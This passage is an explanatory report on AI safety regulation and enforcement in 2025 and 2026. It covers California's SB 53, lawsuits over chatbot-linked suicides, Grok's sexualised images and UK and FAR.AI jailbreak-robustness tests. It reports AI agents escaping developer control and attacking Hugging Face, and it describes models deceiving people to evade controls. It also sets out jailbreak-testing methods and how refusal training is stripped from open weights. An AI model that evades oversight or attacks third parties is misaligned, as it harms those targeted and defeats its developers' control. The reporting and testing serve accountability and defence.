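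The code will probably change more at companies that had done less. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. For the others, a full assessment with outside evaluators would be new work, and the AI Office will find it hard to check from documents alone whether they do it well. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and computing use itself.

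## September 2025 onward: California's SB 53 and later state laws

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but it gives developers more freedom than the EU code does to decide what goes into them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and its duties took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

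Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected that it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model would be used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He then convened a group of experts to advise on AI policy, and state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed that bill with SB 53.

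### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The AI law archive AGORA reproduces the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous year.

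These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines by size and by route. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
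- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Two hypothetical cases show how the definition works. In the first, a developer's tests suggest that a model could give a novice expert-level help to release a toxic gas in a station, seriously injuring 60 people. Nobody has tried this, and no newspaper has covered it. If the risk is foreseeable and material, it is catastrophic under the law, and the developer's framework must address it. In the second, a chatbot encourages 200 people to harm themselves, in separate conversations over a year, and newspapers cover the story for months. This harm falls outside the definition because no single incident hurts more than 50 people and the conversations don't fit any of the three routes. California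 regulates companion chatbots under a different law.

Press coverage makes no difference in either case. But the second case hurts more than three times as many people as the first would, so the law sorts harms by the severity of a single incident, not by their expected total. Probability matters only through the words "foreseeable and material", which the law doesn't quantify. Some harms are hard to sort this way. An AI agent that ran scams by itself could be committing theft, one of the listed crimes, but the statute doesn't specify whether a million small thefts by the same agent count as one incident.

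SB 53's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A summer 2025 draft of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had set the threshold higher, at more than 100 people.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion resembles the idea of uplift, but a developer can't use it to excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

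### Duties since January 2026

| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | By the time of release |
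| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous reporting channel | At all times |

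Most reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. In the most urgent cases, developers must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report evidence of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The rules do not cover disclosures to journalists. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.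 At large developers, directors and officers must see employees' anonymous reports at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them.

### A promise of the company's own choosing

A framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of unreleased models. But the law mostly requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one. It sets no minimum amount of testing and requires no particular safeguard. A company that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

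This gives companies a reason to be vague. A promise to complete 1,000 hours of red-teaming before every release is much easier to check, and to break, than a promise of "appropriate" red-teaming. The law counters this a little by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company also has to publicly justify material changes to its framework. But neither rule requires the first version of the framework to be precise.

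The penalty is small for companies of this size. The hypothetical developer in earlier sections would save $40 million a year by switching off its classifiers. If its framework promised to use them, the maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million. The developer could avoid even that by first changing the framework and then publishing its reasons within 30 days. The main restraint would be the embarrassment of having to explain itself. The law therefore depends heavily on publicity for its effect, although its definition of catastrophic risk does not include publicity.

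In the first alleged breach, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted the framework's vague wording to mean that this rating required extra protection against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

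OpenAI rejected this reading but told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt before the release. That objection is fair, because a framework binds a company less than it seems to if the company can settle its meaning in the report on the model in dispute. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

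SB 53 has probably made it harder for companies to drop a threshold unnoticed, while giving their lawyers a reason to keep thresholds loose. One dispute is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

### Frameworks and incidents in the first year

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic already assessed most of these risks.

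Anthropic's compliance framework is a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commitment that appears only in the older policy may therefore be harder to enforce under SB 53, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply to statements in that policy.

Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries starting in January 2027.

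California said that the best-known AI incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply again. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls is the only category that doesn't require an injury or a huge loss, but it counts only if the episode demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

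High thresholds leave out near misses, so they make more sense for deciding which harms to prevent than for deciding which incidents to report. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted his original bill.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An incident would be defined by what the model did, so it could qualify without causing any deaths or a billion-dollar loss.

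### The attorney general's lawsuit

State attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a change in the law. In an August 2026 letter, several states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

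California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it.

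The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, even though broken policies and misleading statements about safety are close to what SB 53 prohibits. One likely reason is that Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its own framework. The older laws also don't require 50 injuries.

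Press attention can distract from severe risks, but in this case it drew officials to a warning sign that SB 53's reporting rules had missed. The attack was in the news for weeks, although nobody had reported a death or injury from it. It was evidence that a developer could lose control of models capable of serious cyberattacks, which is one of the three routes to catastrophe in the statute.

### New York and Illinois

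New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes an earlier version of the bill New York enacted, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. This test suits frequent harms much better than rare ones. An attack with a 0.1% chance of happening each year would hardly count as a probable consequence, even if it would kill 100,000 people, but California's "foreseeable and material risk" standard can include it.

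Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, largely copies SB 53 but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors will have access to all the materials they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). State officials can see the full reports, while the public gets summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

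An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the resulting enforcement as more "trust" than "verify". In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which set criteria for AI auditors and create a state register of them by 2029, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Xinhua reports that a software trade group opposed the new laws as premature because national and international standards were still developing.

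Audits would make it much harder for a developer to ignore its framework, since auditors with access to internal records would check whether it was followed. They wouldn't necessarily make the framework stricter. A developer that has promised only "appropriate" testing can pass an audit more easily than one that has promised 1,000 hours, so audits could give developers more reason to be vague. To correct for this, auditors would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

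### Federal pre-emption

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal. Under the draft, federally licensed organisations would check large developers' compliance twice a year and assess whether the developers' frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

Federal legislation could also displace, or pre-empt, the state laws, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that does so. Congress struck down an early proposal to ban state AI regulation, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In late 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt, in the annual defence bill, and Attorney General Bonta objected to the Federal Communications Commission's inquiry into pre-emption. New York opened registration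 for developers in the autumn of 2026, so it was evidently preparing for its own law to stand.

Developers have mostly asked for national rules, though on different terms. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California on OpenAI's behalf to accept federal and international frameworks as a way of meeting state requirements. SB 53 has a narrower provision, under which the Office of Emergency Services may let a company follow a federal standard for incident reports if that standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if there is a rigorous federal regime, and only for the specific functions that regime covers.

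### Did the law add anything?

Much of SB 53 describes what leading developers already did. The legislature noted in the statute that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. A California State Senate press release on the bill said it "codifies these voluntary commitments". Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* notes that sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law basically calls for a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

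Anthropic argues that the law keeps commitments from being "abandoned quietly" later, as Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*. This is correct, because before 2026 a company could have deleted its framework without explanation. Now it must have one and publish its reasons for any material change. The law also gives legal protection to employees who report a breach to the authorities, which a voluntary framework could not do. But a company can still abandon a commitment openly, and the law doesn't require its reasons to be good.

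It is much harder to show that SB 53 moved staff, computing power or testing toward severe harms. Companies have had to write compliance documents, run reporting channels and prepare summaries for the state. No developer appears to have credited the law with prompting a new biological test or a stronger classifier. Anthropic praised the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, which suggests the company didn't expect to have to change much.

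The clearest new spending in 2026 followed OpenAI's own cybersecurity incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said stronger security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work" and computing power, and had delayed research at great cost. OpenAI also paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it had better controls. SB 53 had been in force for months by then but hadn't prevented the weaknesses that OpenAI was paying to fix.

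OpenAI asked for a tougher law after it had begun to bear these costs, and a developer that has already paid for safeguards has an obvious interest in making its rivals pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if the requirements eventually applied to more companies. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and both could be true.

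## 2025 and 2026: Lawsuits and scandals direct effort elsewhere

While legislators were writing rules about catastrophic risks, families and regulators were pressing AI companies over harms that had already happened. Much of the pressure concerned the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots, and sexual images of real people that users made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Some companies changed their products within weeks.

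### Lawsuits over young users' suicides

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

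A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI previewed changes it planned for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services, and trusted contacts users could add. OpenAI was also starting to send some conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently. It launched parental controls at the end of September. In January 2026 it began estimating which users were under 18 so it could restrict what ChatGPT discussed with them.

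In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would introduce age checks and, from 25 November, stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a bigger concession than adding a filter, because it withdrew the company's main product from some of its regular users. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

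*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that filed it.

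### What OpenAI measured

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) pointed out that this is over a million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap.

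More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers for OpenAI, rated the model's responses or advised on the approach. The company then compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of each type.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers, August GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
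| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

On the difficult conversations, the score for suicide rose least because it started highest. OpenAI already tested models for suicide and self-harm before release, and after the lawsuit it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests. The publicity seems to have expanded and sped up existing work more than it started new work. OpenAI didn't announce a score that a model must reach before release, so these tests don't work like a capability threshold.

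OpenAI also wrote the definition of an acceptable answer. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm, but they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The figures are good evidence that ChatGPT answered better, but none of them measures deaths or injuries, so they don't show how many people this helped.

### California's companion-chatbot law

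Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. California's legislature had passed both in the same session. SB 243 covers companies that run companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user.

Since January 2026 these companies have had to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027 it must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals it made.

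SB 243 prescribes particular safeguards, whereas SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own. This is probably in part because legislators could see what had gone wrong in real cases when they wrote SB 243, but had no AI-assisted biological attack to study for SB 53. SB 243 also lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 2,000 injured users each proved one violation, the company would owe at least $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

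### Sexualised images from Grok

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. Users could then ask Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

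Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. X typically found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, but a newly edited photograph wouldn't match.

For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. With so few people on that work, xAI seems to have neglected both catastrophic risks and image abuse, so a focus on catastrophes is unlikely to explain why it overlooked the abuse.

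Amid the criticism, xAI limited image generation to paying users. X then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users of the app could still make such edits. xAI also advertised new safety jobs, including one to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

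In January, California's attorney general, the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Some victims also went to court. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued for negligence, PBS reported. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) describes a British legislator's request for a court order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards.

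The Commission's case, still open in December, rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The same weakness could affect the EU's code for general-purpose AI, because it also depends on companies to identify many of their own risks.

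### The EU ban on nudification apps

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers systems built to make such material and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). General image generators therefore need safeguards too. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

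On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that the ten drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. He and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person. No site rejected the photograph for its content, and six produced a nude image for free. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that one site operating under Estonian law appeared to have gone offline.

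At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so better safeguards at OpenAI or Google wouldn't stop them. Regulators can also try to keep users from reaching the sites. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

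### How the penalties compare

| Rule | Harm | Who can act | Maximum penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and consumer protection law | Injuries, deaths and misleading claims | Victims, families, state attorneys general | Varies by state and claim |
| SB 243 | Self-harm and sexual content from companion chatbots | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
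| EU nudification ban | Sexual images without consent; child sexual abuse material | National authorities, the AI Office, and individuals in court | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Large-scale harms, including CBRN weapons | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |

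A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay €700 million for breaking the nudification ban, but at most €300 million for failing to assess whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The first offence is also much easier to prove. A victim can show a court the image, while regulators would need specialists to decide whether a company's biological testing was adequate.

Lost customers are a less reliable deterrent, since the scandal helped xAI's business, at least at first. Worldwide downloads of Grok were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and the app entered the top ten on Apple's chart. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the controversy had brought it to wider attention.

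### The case for putting present harms first

People who want developers to concentrate on harms in the news can point to identifiable victims and large numbers, while catastrophic misuse is still a forecast. By 2026, people had downloaded apps for making deepfake pornography more than 705 million times, according to Euronews (2026). Women in public life are frequent targets. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) linked about one in six women in the European Parliament to deepfake pornography, although for most of them the link was not an actual image but something like a page that led to a nudification tool.

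The fixes can also be quick. OpenAI published its improved scores ten weeks after releasing the version of GPT-5 it used for comparison. xAI needed to invent little, because the largest AI companies already strictly limited edits to images of real people.

A rough calculation shows how much this work might achieve. If 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal plans, that is about 62 million weekly cases a year. If better answers prevented one death per million cases, an invented rate, they would save 62 lives a year. That is more than the 50 a developer would save by halving harm B, the rare catastrophe in the first section's example. At one death per 10 million cases, better answers would save only six.

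Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Many of these people would have been in danger without a chatbot, and some may be safer for having talked to one. The number of conversations is much better known than the number of deaths OpenAI could prevent, so the toll is uncertain here, as it is for bioweapons. But OpenAI can keep measuring the answers, and researchers could study what happens to the people who receive them.

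### Why rare disasters may still need extra rules

The main reply is that companies have more incentive to prevent harms with identifiable victims than to prevent a biological attack. Families of people who died can hire lawyers, and the women whom Grok undressed in images can speak to reporters, but people saved from a biological attack never learn that they were saved.

Lawsuits also deter less, relative to the harm, when damages exceed what a developer is worth. If an attack killed 100,000 people and courts awarded $10 million per death, damages would total $1 trillion. At a 0.1% chance each year, expected damages would be $1 billion a year. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected damages. The developer can pay for a single wrongful death in full, so it faces the full expected damages in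 that case.

This is a good argument for safety frameworks, testing and rules aimed at catastrophes, but it doesn't show that courts and markets already deal adequately with visible harms. Grok gained users during its scandal, the EU's investigation had produced no result after ten months, and a lawsuit over a suicide begins only after someone has died. Shultz and colleagues make a similar complaint about EU rules on deepfakes, which mostly apply after publication and rely on victims to find and report the images. A developer that moved staff away from these harms because it thought the courts were handling them would be making a mistake.

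### Whether the two compete for staff and compute

The major developers don't publish safety budgets broken down by harm, so outsiders can't tell whether safety work on suicide or deepfakes took resources from safety work on weapons.

Some of the resources are hard to transfer, because a psychiatrist can't grade a plan for making a pathogen and a virologist can't judge an answer to a suicidal teenager. Engineers, computing power and time before a launch are easier to move. Both kinds of safeguard also try the same users' patience, because a system that guesses ages will sometimes restrict an adult who may also have had a harmless biology question refused.

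The work can also overlap. OpenAI's safety-reasoning system, for example, covers both self-harm and biology. In a separate account of how it handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes helping ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only across many messages. It uses this for self-harm and threats to others, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Those methods could help catch the long series of questions that Anthropic expects from a novice attacker.

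OpenAI's public record shows no obvious reduction in its work on biological risks after the Raines sued. It activated its bioweapon safeguards for ChatGPT agent the month before the suit, and announced its GPT-5 biological bounty in September, during its 120 days of work on teenagers and people in crisis. It might have done more on biology without the lawsuits, but nothing it has published shows whether it would have.

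Lawsuits over visible harms have also begun to address more severe ones. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing in October 2026 cited the attack on Hugging Face as well as suicides and bad medical advice, and accused OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

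## December 2025: British tests compare protection across harms

Outsiders can't see developers' budgets, but they can get a rough idea of where the effort went by measuring how hard each safeguard is to break. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published such measurements. Its experts needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and about ten minutes for the same model's safeguards against other harms.

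### A tester without regulatory power

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has about 100 employees, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

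The UK AI Security Institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, so its remit already leans toward severe harms. It has no regulatory power, and developers take part voluntarily. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* states its aims as giving governments a better understanding of the risks and helping developers strengthen their systems.

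### Hours to break a safeguard

The institute's testers pose as attackers and search for a universal jailbreak. They measure how much expert time it takes to find one. A jailbreak counts only if the forbidden answers it produces are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This excludes jailbreaks that get a model to answer, but too inaccurately to be useful. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, distinguished this goal from getting a model to say something toxic once.

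The talk and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out on 18 December, contain three main comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
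| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

In the first comparison, the testers broke the older system's safeguards with an attack that was already public, but had to develop a new attack to break the newer system's. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same. But it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Protection could also vary within a single category of misuse, where systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

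Models with openly downloadable weights were much easier to break, by a factor of 15 according to the summary published with Davies's talk. Anyone who has the weights can easily remove the model's training to refuse and switch off any classifiers around it, and the developer can't repair a copy on somebody else's computer. The institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore help mainly by giving governments and defenders time to prepare for the same abilities in open models, which nobody can guard.

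The comparison between harms is the most informative about developers' priorities. Davies noted that a company can describe a new model as robust, and people on Twitter will soon post toxic answers from it. The description and the posts can both be right, because companies have put dedicated work into a narrow set of requests. In this test, toxic answers were the easier ones to get from the model, although we would expect them to be harder to get if developers had simply followed the headlines, since anyone can screenshot them.

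Davies didn't list the other harms, however, and the time experts need to break a chatbot's safeguards is a poor measure of protection against many harms in the news. For example, a suicidal teenager who confides in a chatbot isn't trying to break its safeguards. The institute studies that kind of harm with surveys and trials instead. In one survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

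### From hours to effort

The institute attributes the differences mostly to the effort and resources companies put into building and testing defences, and to which systems they choose to give the best ones. This explanation is plausible, but the hours alone are weak evidence for it.

Each row of the table compares only two times, and finding a jailbreak involves luck. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break, and the expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of work on either. The probability that one time is at least *r* times the other is then 2/(1 + *r*). Luck alone would produce a gap of at least tenfold in 18% of such pairs, at least thirtyfold in about 6%, and at least fortyfold in about 5%. The institute presumably chose striking examples from a larger set, which makes big gaps even more likely. The gap between the two generations is more convincing than this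 calculation suggests, because a known attack worked on one system and the testers had to invent one for the other.

The institute also checked whether more capable models are more robust to attack. It used results from a public competition to attack AI agents, run with the security company Gray Swan. It compared the attack success rate for each model with the model's score on GPQA, the science test that Fable 5's classifier disrupted so heavily. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation was about 0.31, so more capable models did slightly better.

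Davies said some people once hoped that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse, and this result counts against that hope. It doesn't show that effort accounts for the other 90%. The competition also covered many kinds of malicious request, so it can't explain the times for biology in particular. A better argument for effort is that the gains in biology followed specific additions, such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training of models to reason about safety rules. The institute's staff saw some of this work from the inside, but readers can't check their judgement against any company's spending because the institute doesn't name the models.

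The institute offers another reason biology might look better protected. A category with fewer harmless uses is easier to defend, because a strict safeguard inconveniences fewer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests on its subject. If 0.5% of all requests concern biology, it blocks 50 harmless requests per million. If 20% concern programming, a similar classifier for cyberattacks blocks 2,000 per million. A developer could spend the same amount on both classifiers and still have to make the second much more lenient.

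The testers' skill affects the results too. Experts who know how a safeguard works will break it sooner than most criminals would, but their times show how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not how long it takes to use one. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, a novice can copy it in minutes, and it will keep working until the developer fixes it. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

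### Rivals with weaker safeguards

The difference between providers bears on whether companies would have built these safeguards without outside pressure. An attacker who needs five hours to break one company's model can try a competitor's and perhaps succeed in 30 minutes. A larger comparison in July 2026 named the models and found the same unevenness, which matters because a single tenfold gap could easily be luck.

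For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, researchers at FAR.AI assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

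| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they aren't market prices. The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound because the researchers found no universal jailbreak for those two models.

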